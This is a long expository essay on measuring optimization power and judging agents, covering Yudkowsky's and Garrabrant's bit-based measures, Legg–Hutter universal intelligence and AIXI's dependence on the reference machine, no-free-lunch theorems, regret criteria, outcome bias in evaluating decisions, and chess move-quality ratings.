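MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also checked Yudkowsky's measure against their requirements and showed that it fails the fifth. Their counterexample has three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action gives 3 for certain, and another gives an even chance of 0 or 4.

The gamble has an expected payoff of 2, compared with the certain 3. The baseline's expected payoff is (0 + 3 + 4) ÷ 3, or about 2.33, so an agent that takes the gamble would have done better on average by leaving things alone.

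Scored by rank, the outcomes get 0, 0.585 and 1.585 bits, like the three options in Mennen's example. The certain 3 scores 0.585 bits, the gamble averages 0.79 bits (half of 1.585), and the baseline averages 0.72 bits. The rank-based score therefore puts the gamble first, the baseline second and the certain 3 last, which is the reverse of their order by expected payoff.

If we change the middle utility from 3 to 1, the order of the outcomes and all the bits stay the same. But the expected payoffs are now 2 for the gamble, 1.67 for the baseline and 1 for the certain outcome, so the rank-based order is correct. Whether the score agrees with the agent's interests therefore depends on the sizes of the utilities, which the score leaves out.

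### Garrabrant's measure

If the six requirements together lead back to expected payoff, we can try dropping one. Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that drops convex-linearity. It starts by rating how much each action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. An agent's score is the size of the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as good a result. An agent that disturbs the world more than its result required gets no credit for the excess.

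MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measured disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of saying how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p, r) = Σ p(x) × log₂ (p(x) ÷ r(x))

The sum runs over all outcomes x, and the divergence is 0 only if p and r are the same. If the agent improves on the baseline p, its score is the smallest D(p, r) among all distributions r with at least as high an expected payoff as the agent's q. Garrabrant's idea covers only improvements, so MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added a negative part. If the agent lowers the expected payoff, its score is minus the smallest D(q, r) among all distributions r with at least as high an expected payoff as p. The size of this negative score is the smallest change to q, measured by D, that would bring the expected payoff back to at least the baseline level.

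In the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the distribution closest to the baseline with an expected payoff of at least 3 gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Its expected payoff is exactly 3. The divergence between the two distributions is 1/3 × (log₂ 2 + log₂ 1 + log₂ (2/3)), or about 0.14 bits, which is the score for getting 3 with certainty.

Because the gamble lowers the expected payoff, we start from it and find the closest distribution with an expected payoff of at least 2.33. That distribution gives the 0 a probability of 5/12 and the 4 a probability of 7/12, instead of 1/2 each. Its divergence from the gamble is about 0.02 bits, so the gamble scores −0.02.

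| Option | Expected payoff | Average bits by rank | Garrabrant's measure, with the negative part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 3 | 3 | 0.585 | +0.14 |
| Baseline | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 | −0.02 |

Garrabrant's measure ranks the options by expected payoff. It also separates Mennen's two agents, which score about +0.49 and −0.51. It still uses bits and doesn't require choosing a k. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found it interesting and "not obviously weird".

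The drawback of dropping convex-linearity is that an agent's score is no longer an average of scores for the outcomes it might reach, so the measure applies only to a whole distribution of outcomes. Suppose the baseline gives an even chance of success and failure, and a plan that raises the chance of success to 90% scores 0.74 bits. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to use the plan or do nothing succeeds 70% of the time. Averaging the plan's score with the zero for doing nothing gives 0.37 bits, but the agent scores only 0.13.

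Another problem is that the score is infinite for any agent certain to reach its best outcome, as long as the baseline allowed for something worse. Only distributions that rule out every worse outcome do as well, and their divergence from the baseline is infinite. Two such agents therefore tie, even if one had two alternatives and the other had a million. Taking the divergence in the other direction would give finite scores in these cases, equal to Yudkowsky's. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel did say that other notions of disturbance were possible.

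An older theory also combines utility with the distance from a reference distribution. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) describes what an agent with limited resources should do, and counts the distance against the utility the agent can gain. Garrabrant instead uses the distance to measure how much credit the agent deserves for the result.

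### The case for using only an ordering

Altair later gave up on putting utilities into the definition. His draft introduction to optimization describes the criterion as an ordering of states and "emphatically not a utility function".

His reason is that optimization covers more than agents. A ball rolling downhill doesn't choose between gambles, so nothing about it could determine how much better one position is than another. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page by Altair's research group Dovetail, adds a mathematical reason. A theorem that needs only an ordering makes fewer assumptions about the world, so it applies to more systems.

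In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair gave an example where an ordering of states isn't enough to choose between two gambles. Suppose there are five states, A to E, from worst to best. One gamble gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected payoff of 2.4. The second gamble is better if E is worth a little more than 4, and worse if E is worth a little less. Altair's point was that natural selection never has to make such a choice, because it produces many random mutations and some of the organisms die.

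Another commenter wondered whether we could assign weights to the states of a system without preferences. If a ball gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies might serve as something like utilities. The commenter saw a problem with judging the ball's typical behaviour by utilities taken from that same behaviour. Altair replied that he had never needed weights and had been working only on deterministic systems, where there is just one path and no question of how often something happens.

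This makes his position less opposed to Mennen's than it first appears. Mennen's argument is about agents choosing between options whose value they don't know exactly, and Altair agrees that agents need utilities when outcomes are uncertain. *Order-theoretic optimization* also concedes that an ordering shows whether a system is moving upwards, but typically not which of two systems is optimizing more strongly. Comparing their strength requires a probability measure or a utility function. Dovetail's *Optimization* lists expected utility as a measure, but only for systems that contain an identifiable optimizer.

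### Much harder to find but hardly better

A stronger objection to counting payoffs is that an agent's score then depends on how much there was to gain. A commenter raised a version of this objection to two of MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's requirements, the one about unchanged payoffs and the one about higher payoffs. Someone who wants money can take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, their measure gives it the higher score, although getting away with a robbery is presumably harder. The reply was that we might want to give credit only for useful optimization. If the robber neither enjoys robbery nor earns much from it, his success may not be very impressive, even if it was difficult.

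Stuart Armstrong had raised a related issue in 2012, in *How to measure optimisation power*. He objected that Yudkowsky's bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and Armstrong thought such an AI was nothing to fear.

One commenter answered that this was an advantage of the measure. If a much rarer solution is only slightly better, the world doesn't allow much improvement in that direction, and this isn't the optimizer's fault. Another gave an example in which all solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to reach 0.99. A further 100 bits can add at most 0.01, because it is easy to get close to the best solution in this problem.

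Two utility functions can also rank solutions in the same order but disagree about how much better one is than another. As a third commenter pointed out, an investor who wants to maximize money and one who wants to maximize the logarithm of money rank guaranteed amounts in the same order. But the first values going from $1 million to $2 million ten times as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, while the second values them equally. Someone else added that the two investors would rank lotteries differently, so the difference between them is real.

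Armstrong asked what an AI could do to the world, and the size of the effect clearly matters for that question. But Mennen's own argument from estimation errors supports the replies to Armstrong on the question of which agent optimizes better. Suppose 1,000 solutions are all worth between 0.99 and 1. An agent whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 will pick the best one little more often than once in 1,000 attempts, because its errors are much larger than the differences between the solutions. An agent that picks the best one every time must estimate far more accurately, yet its payoff is at most 0.01 higher. This agent deserves a great deal of credit for that last 0.01 if payoffs matter because they show how accurate an agent's estimates are, but almost none if payoffs matter for their own sake.

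## Judging by expected payoff over many problems

On an imaginary world called Lottery Planet, a million people each pay 1 for a lottery ticket, and one of them wins 500,000. The winner gains 499,999 and the others each lose 1, so a ticket loses 0.5 on average. If we ranked people by realised payoff, the winner would come first, far above anyone who stayed out of the lottery, although staying out is the better policy for anyone whose utility is proportional to money.

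Repeating the lottery doesn't help if we keep looking at whoever is on top. Suppose the same million people buy a ticket in each of a thousand draws. The average buyer loses 500, and at most 1,000 of them ever win, but those few are still the richest people on the planet. To judge by expected payoff, we compare the policies and not the people. Always buying brings −0.5 per draw and never buying brings 0. (How many draws we would need to estimate these averages from results alone is a separate matter.)

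### Winning systematically

According to the forum post *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, Yudkowsky aimed his slogan that rationality is "systematized winning" at people who clung to rituals of logic that got in the way of their goals. He also aimed it at critics who took such people as proof that rationality doesn't work. Without that context, the slogan sounds like a demand for results.

Defenders of the slogan stress that they mean expected winning. They think that if other agents predictably and repeatedly beat you, you have reason to reconsider what you call rational. Someone who doesn't enter a lottery does worse than the winner, but not predictably, because nobody could have identified the winning ticket before the draw. She does better on average than the people who bought tickets.

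As with the lucky guess at the safe, the probabilities used to calculate expected payoff can't simply be the agent's own. Otherwise, someone who bought a lottery ticket and felt certain of winning would count as a very good optimizer.

*Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* accepts that rationalists should win, but argues against using success in life to test whether someone is getting more rational. Success comes slowly and depends heavily on chance, and people often achieve it by copying their neighbours and working hard. The post instead defines rationality as the study of ways of thinking that lead to better beliefs and decisions.

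### Universal intelligence

The lottery is a single problem, and an agent could do well in it without being much good at anything else. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter average over problems as well as over chance. They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

At each step, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

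- π is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the policy in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program runs on a reference machine, which is an idealized computer that can run any program.
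- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means that we add up the results for all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can never exceed 1.

Which agent gets more reward can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has 90 and the explorer 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to pick a horizon for every problem, so they limited the total reward and let each environment determine how much reward it gives early and late.

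We need weights because there are infinitely many environments, and giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. A test that rewarded 58 as often as 10 would give no credit for seeing the obvious pattern.

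Their example of "dumb luck" shows how averaging reduces the effect of a single misleading result. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. A player gets each note by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, any alert player will say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The dim player does better in this environment, but the environment takes a longer program to describe than one in which yes always pays, so it counts for less in the average.

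Averaging over many problems doesn't help if extra insight is harmful in all of them. *Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range*, a forum discussion of the definition, considers a case in which every environment has three levels of depth. An agent that understands only the first level takes an action worth 10, one that also understands the second takes an action worth −10, and one that understands all three takes an action worth 20. The agent that understands two levels has the lowest expected payoff, even though it understands more than the agent that scores 10.

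The measure also doesn't address the question levin asked about AlphaZero and Deep Blue. Deep Blue plays superb chess but scores very low because it does nothing useful anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which actions have brought reward and mostly repeats them.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes this as the definition's major drawback. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random and testing agents on them.

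### Three coin games

We can see how much the weights matter by adapting a game from *Universal Intelligence*. In each of ten rounds, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads. A correct guess earns 0.1, so the total can't exceed 1. In the first version the coins are fair, in the second both coins have two heads, and in the third the tosser makes the number of heads alternate between one and two, starting with one.

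The steady player always guesses one head. The copier guesses one head in the first round and then repeats whatever number came up last. With fair coins, the steady player is right half the time. The copier is right half the time in the first round and 3/8 of the time after that, for an expected total of 0.39.

Suppose the shortest programs for the three games are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, and the reference machine determines which game gets which length.

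| | Steady player | Copier | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed coins | 0 | 0.90 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Fair coins | 0.50 | 0.39 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Alternating results | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Weighted total, machine A | 0.19 | 0.56 | | |
| Weighted total, machine B | 0.38 | 0.33 | | |

The copier is far ahead on machine A and slightly behind on machine B, although the players, the games and the expected payoffs in each game are the same. Each program's length differs by at most two bits between the two machines.

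### Counting programs that do as well

Kosoy's suggestion of using random programs as a baseline combines expected payoff with Yudkowsky's idea of counting how rare a result is. We fix a utility function and the probabilities of the environments, and calculate the policy's expected payoff. We then ask what share of programs, weighted by simplicity, would do at least as well in expectation:

Score(π) = −log₂ P(a random program's expected payoff is at least π's)

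This measure ranks policies, whereas Yudkowsky's ranks the outcomes that happened. Someone who opens the safe with a lucky guess therefore scores almost nothing, because any program that guesses a combination has the same chance of opening it. A policy of finding out the combination before dialling scores much higher, because few short programs can do that.

Complexity also doesn't raise a policy's score unless it raises the payoff. With machine A's weights, always guessing two heads earns 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the copier. Suppose the baseline assigns a probability of 1/8 to that simpler policy and 1/32 to the copier, and every other program earns less than the copier. The copier then scores −log₂ (5/32), or 2.7 bits, and the simpler policy scores 3 bits.

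With the utility function and all the probabilities fixed, a policy with a higher expected payoff never gets a lower score on this measure. Scoring in bits instead of utility removes the need to choose a zero and a unit, and it means that the size of a payoff matters only when we average over chance. Mennen's two agents would still tie if the programs for choosing their options were equally short.

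Kosoy has a fuller version for agents whose goals we don't know. We can look for any goal and any beliefs about the world that would make the agent's policy hard to match, but we have to subtract the bits needed to describe the goal and the bits by which the beliefs depart from a standard set of probabilities. Without these penalties, a series of coin flips could count as optimized, because we could choose whatever sequence came up as the goal. We still have to choose the standard probabilities and the programming language used to describe the goal.

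### No free lunch

The main objection to ranking agents by expected payoff is that the ranking depends on the distribution of problems. David Wolpert and William Macready gave a version of this objection in their no-free-lunch theorem of 1997, which is about search. We have a finite set of candidate solutions, and an unknown function f gives each of them one of finitely many values. A search algorithm examines candidates one at a time, using the values it has seen to choose the next. It never examines the same candidate twice, and its performance depends only on the values it has found after a given number of steps. For any two algorithms A and B, the theorem gives:

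Σ E(Φ given f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ given f, m, B)

Here Φ is performance, m is the number of candidates examined, E is the expected value, and the sum runs over every possible function f with equal weight. Every search algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose there are three boxes in a row and each may or may not contain a coin, which makes eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and wants to find at least one coin. One searcher always opens the left and middle boxes. Another opens the left box first, then the middle one if she found a coin and the right one if she didn't. Each succeeds in six of the eight arrangements. Neither can learn anything about the other boxes by opening the left one, because whatever it contains, the next box is full in half of the remaining arrangements.

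The two searchers can do equally well on average over fewer than eight arrangements. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all algorithms do equally well on a finite set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that rearranging a function's values among the candidates always gives another function in the set. If we remove the arrangement with three empty boxes, the set is still closed, and both searchers succeed in six cases out of seven. If we instead remove the arrangement in which only the right box is full, the set is no longer closed, because moving a lone coin from the middle box to the right one gives the arrangement we removed. The first searcher still succeeds in six cases out of seven, but the second succeeds in only five.

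Very few sets of functions are closed in this way, and Igel and Toussaint think practical classes of problems are unlikely to be among them. The theorem also relies on finite sets. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that the theorem fails for functions on the real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

These results make it unlikely that all agents are equally good in practice, but they don't show which are better. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says the theorem's main lesson is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems. He says the theorem was never meant to recommend treating all problems as equally likely. When we are looking for a peak, an algorithm that climbs towards high values has no general advantage over one that descends. Real problems aren't uniformly distributed,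 but that alone doesn't give the climber an advantage, because their distribution might favour the descender. Wolpert proves that the algorithms also tie when we average over all possible distributions.

Past success doesn't solve this problem either. In one of his examples, Professor Smith's algorithms have usually beaten Professor Jones's. Without some assumption about which problems are coming, the prediction that Jones's will now do better has as much formal support as the natural expectation that Smith's will keep winning.

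Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence, because they don't weight all environments equally. Tor Lattimore and Hutter make a similar argument, and Wolpert answers that favouring simple hypotheses amounts to assuming a particular distribution. I think these positions are compatible. The weights let universal intelligence separate good agents from bad ones, but the resulting ranking is only as convincing as the weights.

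### Choosing the reference machine

In their earlier paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter proposed picking one reference machine and sticking to it. They noted that switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. But changing the length by a fixed number of bits multiplies the weight by a fixed factor, and a two-bit change was enough to reverse the ranking in the coin games. By 2007 they acknowledged that the choice of machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents and simple machines.

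AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward, and its beliefs are the same kind of weights that the judge uses. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI gets the highest possible universal intelligence if the judge uses the machine that AIXI was built with. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states more generally that, for any given set of weights, the policies with maximal intelligence are exactly those that maximize expected payoff according to those weights. A top-scoring agent therefore acts as if it shared the judge's beliefs.

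If the judge uses another machine, AIXI can do terribly. We find AIXI's first action and imagine an environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other action to a reward of 1 forever. We then choose a machine on which this environment gets 99.9% of the weight. AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter also proved that for any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like. Their proof gives a large weight to an environment that seems normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. An agent that believes it is in this environment won't deviate unless it expects very little reward from following the policy, so it never learns that the belief is false. Such beliefs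 could make AIXI predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, while random guessing would get half right.

Leike and Hutter proved that, without weights on the environments, no policy is better than another, where "better" means doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. When two policies choose differently, for either one there is an environment that pays 1 forever for its choice and 0 forever for the other's.

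We could try to exclude obviously rigged machines, such as one that gives 99.9% of the weight to one strange environment, by allowing only simple or natural machines. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) takes up Legg and Hutter's suggestion of choosing the machine with the fewest internal states. We could instead require that the new machine can imitate an ordinary one with a short program, but Leike and Hutter calculated that this wouldn't rule out their threatening environments. About ten bits are enough for a machine whose weights keep AIXI to a fixed policy until its expected payoff falls to 0.001. Also requiring that the ordinary machine can imitate the new one with a short program would exclude threats that enforce complicated policies, but we would still have to decide what counts as an ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter also describe how Markus Müller tried to find natural machines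 by looking at how easily machines imitate each other, and failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

Later work still requires this choice. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a family of intelligence measures, one for each way of weighting environments. Legg and Hutter's measure is one member, and the paper calls the choice of machine for it "highly nontrivial".

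### Worst cases and chosen problems

We can compare agents without weighting the problems if we use worst-case regret. An agent's regret in an environment is the best expected payoff that any policy could get there minus the agent's own expected payoff. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across the environments.

In the coin games, the best possible payoffs are 1 with two-headed coins, 0.5 with fair coins and 1 with alternating results. The steady player's largest regret is 1, with the two-headed coins, and the copier's is 0.9, with the alternating results, so the copier is slightly better by this measure. But if we drop the game with two-headed coins, the steady player's largest regret falls to 0.5 while the copier's stays at 0.9. Comparing largest regrets doesn't require weights, but we still have to decide which problems to include.

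Comparing agents by their largest regret over all computable environments doesn't work, because they all tie. For example, suppose an agent has one try at opening a safe, with no clue to the combination, and gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. If there are a million possible combinations, there is at least one that the agent dials with a probability of no more than one in a million. In the environment where that combination is correct, the agent's regret is at least 0.999999. Adding more combinations brings this minimum as close to 1 as we like, so no agent can guarantee that its regret stays below any fixed number less than 1.

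Leike and Hutter discuss a criterion based only on long-run success. An agent meets it if, in every computable environment, the average gap between its expected payoff and the best one still available shrinks to zero. The criterion doesn't depend on the reference machine, and it isn't trivial, since AIXI fails it while the agent BayesExp passes. Its weakness is that it compares the agent only with the best payoff still available, so an agent that enters a state it can never leave, where every action gives a payoff of 0, has no gap from then on. BayesExp also has to keep exploring even when it knows that doing so will probably greatly reduce its payoff or be dangerous. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard and leave open what a better one would be.

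The more practical reply is to choose a distribution of problems that matters to us and judge optimizers only relative to it. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have put thousands of person-years into it, and presumably their algorithms now suit the kinds of routes they care about. Nobody needs those algorithms to do well on every possible function. We can restrict universal intelligence in the same way. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that its formula still gives a measure of intelligence if we use a smaller set of environments.

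If fair coins and alternating results get equal weight, the copier beats the steady player whenever two-headed coins get more than about 22% of the total weight. Two people could therefore disagree considerably about how common two-headed coins are and still agree on who is the better player. Someone who put the figure at 10% would rank the steady player higher, and we couldn't prove that person wrong by learning more about the two players.

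## Judging by the quality of the decision

To rank agents by expected payoff over many problems, we have to decide how much each problem counts. If we judge by process instead, we can start with a single decision. We ask what the agent knew when it chose and how well it used that knowledge, and we ignore anything learned afterwards.

The main argument for judging an agent by its decisions is that it controls what it chooses but not how luck affects the result. Decision analysts, who advise people on choices under uncertainty, regard the difference between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote one of them, Ward Edwards, who wrote that a decision is a bet and that its quality depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". They also quote the philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who complained in 1662 that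 people are blamed for harm caused by chance even when they acted as wisely as they could. Baron and Hershey add the practical point that only a clairvoyant could use a result to improve the choice that led to it.

### A bad bet that wins

Suppose a bet has a 90% chance of losing 100 and a 10% chance of winning 200, and every unit of money matters equally. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 200 = −70. One agent declines the bet. Another knows the same odds, accepts and wins.

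| | Declines | Accepts and wins | Accepts and loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised payoff | 0 | 200 | −100 |
| Expected payoff of the choice | 0 | −70 | −70 |
| Luck | 0 | 270 | −30 |

The winner is 200 ahead of the agent who declined in realised payoff, but 70 behind in the expected payoff of the choice. Someone who accepted and lost would be 300 behind the winner in realised payoff and level with her in expected payoff.

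As with the umbrella, the verdict depends on how much the agent values each outcome. Accepting the bet is the better choice for someone if winning would help him more than nine times as much as losing would hurt him. The verdict also depends on what the agent knew. If the winner had secretly seen how the bet would turn out, her expected payoff was 200 and she didn't win by luck.

### Substantive and procedural rationality

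Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, distinguished two meanings of "rational" in *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* (1976). Behaviour is substantively rational if it is a suitable way to reach the agent's goals in its circumstances. It is procedurally rational if it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation", so procedural rationality depends on the process that led to the behaviour. Simon observed that psychologists usually mean the procedural kind, and that economists had managed without psychology because they assumed the substantive kind. If a firm always does what best serves its goals, we can predict its behaviour from its goals and circumstances without knowing how its managers think.

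Simon's distinction between substantive and procedural rationality differs slightly from the one between results and decisions. Accepting the bet was a poor way to make money even when it won, so the winner was not substantively rational either. Declining was substantively rational whatever the agent's reason, but we would need to know that reason to judge whether it was also procedurally rational.

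An agent may also have to rely on luck when the right answer is already fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reports an example by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, so it requires the bettor to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Suppose the prize is 10, a guess is free and the calculation costs 50. A guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so it is worth 1 on average, while calculating always loses 40.

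Guessing is the sensible procedure, and a guesser who names the right digit has been lucky, although the digit could never have been different. The probabilities in a process-based judgement therefore have to reflect what the agent could reasonably work out as well as what it could observe. (The idea of bounded optimality, which compares an agent with the best that its own machinery could do, takes this further.)

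### Success as a sign of rationality

Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on rationality, used a process standard to correct a common misreading of the slogan "rationality is systematized winning." He drew on a view from cognitive science in which logic, probability theory and decision theory define rationality by setting conditions on how beliefs, values and choices fit together. Someone can meet all of these conditions and still fail for lack of money, intelligence or willpower. In Muehlhauser's view, rationality therefore predicts success only if other things are equal. At the levels people can reach by training today, he thought it predicts success weakly, and less reliably than a large inheritance does.

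One reader added that most successful people would be outside any group of unusually rational people, because most people are outside it. Suppose 1% of people are unusually rational and 20% of them succeed, compared with 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, 2 of the 10 unusually rational ones and 99 of the other 990 would succeed. Only about 2% of the successful people would be unusually rational, even though rationality doubles the chance of success.

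Other readers objected to putting willpower on the same list as money. Someone who knows that he should work but watches television instead has made a poor choice, so a process-based judge should apparently count it against him. A defender of Muehlhauser replied that several systems in a person lead to action but only one weighs reasons, and that we wouldn't call a blind reflex a decision. The two sides disagree about what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its circumstances. Weakness of will is an obstacle, like poverty, if the agent is only the part of the person that deliberates, but it is a defect in how the agent decides if the agent is the whole person.

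### Experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey wanted to know whether people outside decision analysis judge decisions separately from their outcomes. In five experiments, they gave participants all the relevant information the decision maker had, and then told them the result. They used the term "outcome bias" for any effect of the result on participants' ratings.

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions 0.70 higher after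 a success.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the results into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but all seven had done so anyway. Four of the eight believed the results hadn't influenced them, but all four had given higher ratings to decisions that succeeded.

The second experiment, with 41 participants, tested one possible explanation, that a death on the operating table might draw attention to the arguments against operating. Participants rated those arguments as more important after a bad result when a physician had made the choice, but not when the patient had, so this can't be the whole explanation.

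Participants might also have suspected that a physician knew more than the description mentioned. The third experiment therefore used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, and 40 participants rated the decisions from −30 to 30. In one, a man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. If he gambled, they gave him an average of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. If he took the $200, they gave him 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. So even the result of an option he hadn't taken affected his rating.

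People sometimes use "bad decision" to mean one that turned out badly, and participants might have understood the question that way. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey used only the decision ratings from participants who said that results shouldn't count. These 29 people still rated decisions with good results 2.9 points higher on average.

The 111 participants in the fifth experiment were all students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making. They imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, and that each would get $20 if he drew a red card. One deck was half red and half black. The other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. In two of the four versions, the other student chose the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. He either won both times or lost both times.

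Switching away from the mystery deck was a mistake after a win but correct after a loss. If every share of red cards in the mystery deck is equally likely at first, drawing one red card raises the chance that the next is red from 1/2 to about 2/3, and drawing a black card lowers it to about 1/3. The winner gave up an expected $13.33 for an expected $10, while the loser gave up $6.67 for $10. But 13 participants became more willing to let the winner choose for them again, and only one became less willing. For the loser, 3 participants became more willing and 12 became less willing.

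In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure or repeat an earlier answer.

| Study | Participants | Decision | Scale | Rating after a good result | Rating after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, first experiment | 20 | Physician chooses a bypass | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
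| Second experiment | 41 | Physician chooses a bypass | −30 to 30 | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| Third experiment | 40 | Man gambles on $300 instead of taking $200 | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Fourth experiment | 29 | Physician chooses a bypass | −30 to 30 | 18.6 | 15.6 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 692 | Physician or patient chooses a bypass | −3 to 3 | 1.78 | 0.68 |

The effect is clearly real, but neither team included a version without a result, so we can't tell whether success raises the ratings or failure lowers them. Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether the result should count, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average answer was about 4.3, and only 44 people answered 1 or 2. Those 44 still gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, so their ratings, like the students', contradicted their own standard.

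Most people in the replication, however, thought that results should count. Their ratings conflict with what decision analysts believe, but such ratings can't show that the analysts are right. The card experiment is better evidence of a mistake, because it doesn't depend on accepting a process standard. Even participants who cared only about winning money had reason to prefer the student who switched after losing, but the results led many of them to the opposite preference.

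### When a result is evidence about the decision

Baron and Hershey accept that judges can sometimes use results as evidence about the quality of a decision. In their experiments, the decision maker knew nothing that the judges didn't, but outside the laboratory decision makers usually know a lot that judges don't. If we know only that a space shuttle had an accident, they consider it reasonable to suspect that bad decisions caused it. Results are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive us about what they knew.

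Suppose that 100 people accept the bet, of whom 5 have inside knowledge that they will win and 95 know only the odds. All 5 insiders win, so anyone who loses is certainly not an insider. On average, 9.5 of the others also win, so a winner has a 5 in 14.5, or 34%, chance of being an insider, compared with 5% before we knew the result.

The result is evidence here only because we don't know what each person knew. Once we are certain that a winner knew only the odds, we learn nothing more about her decision from her win. Some of Baron and Hershey's participants reasoned as if the result were informative even then. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", as though luck were a lasting trait that could help future patients.

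### Rating chess players by their moves

Chess players normally have Elo ratings, which depend on the results of their games. The scale is set so that a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against him. But a single bad move can lose a game in which all the other moves were excellent. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (2006), therefore tried to compare the fourteen world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik by the quality of their moves. They used the chess program Crafty, which looked twelve moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. For each position, they compared the program's evaluation of its own preferred move with its evaluation of the move that the champion played:

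Mean loss = Σ |evaluation of best move − evaluation of move played| ÷ number of moves

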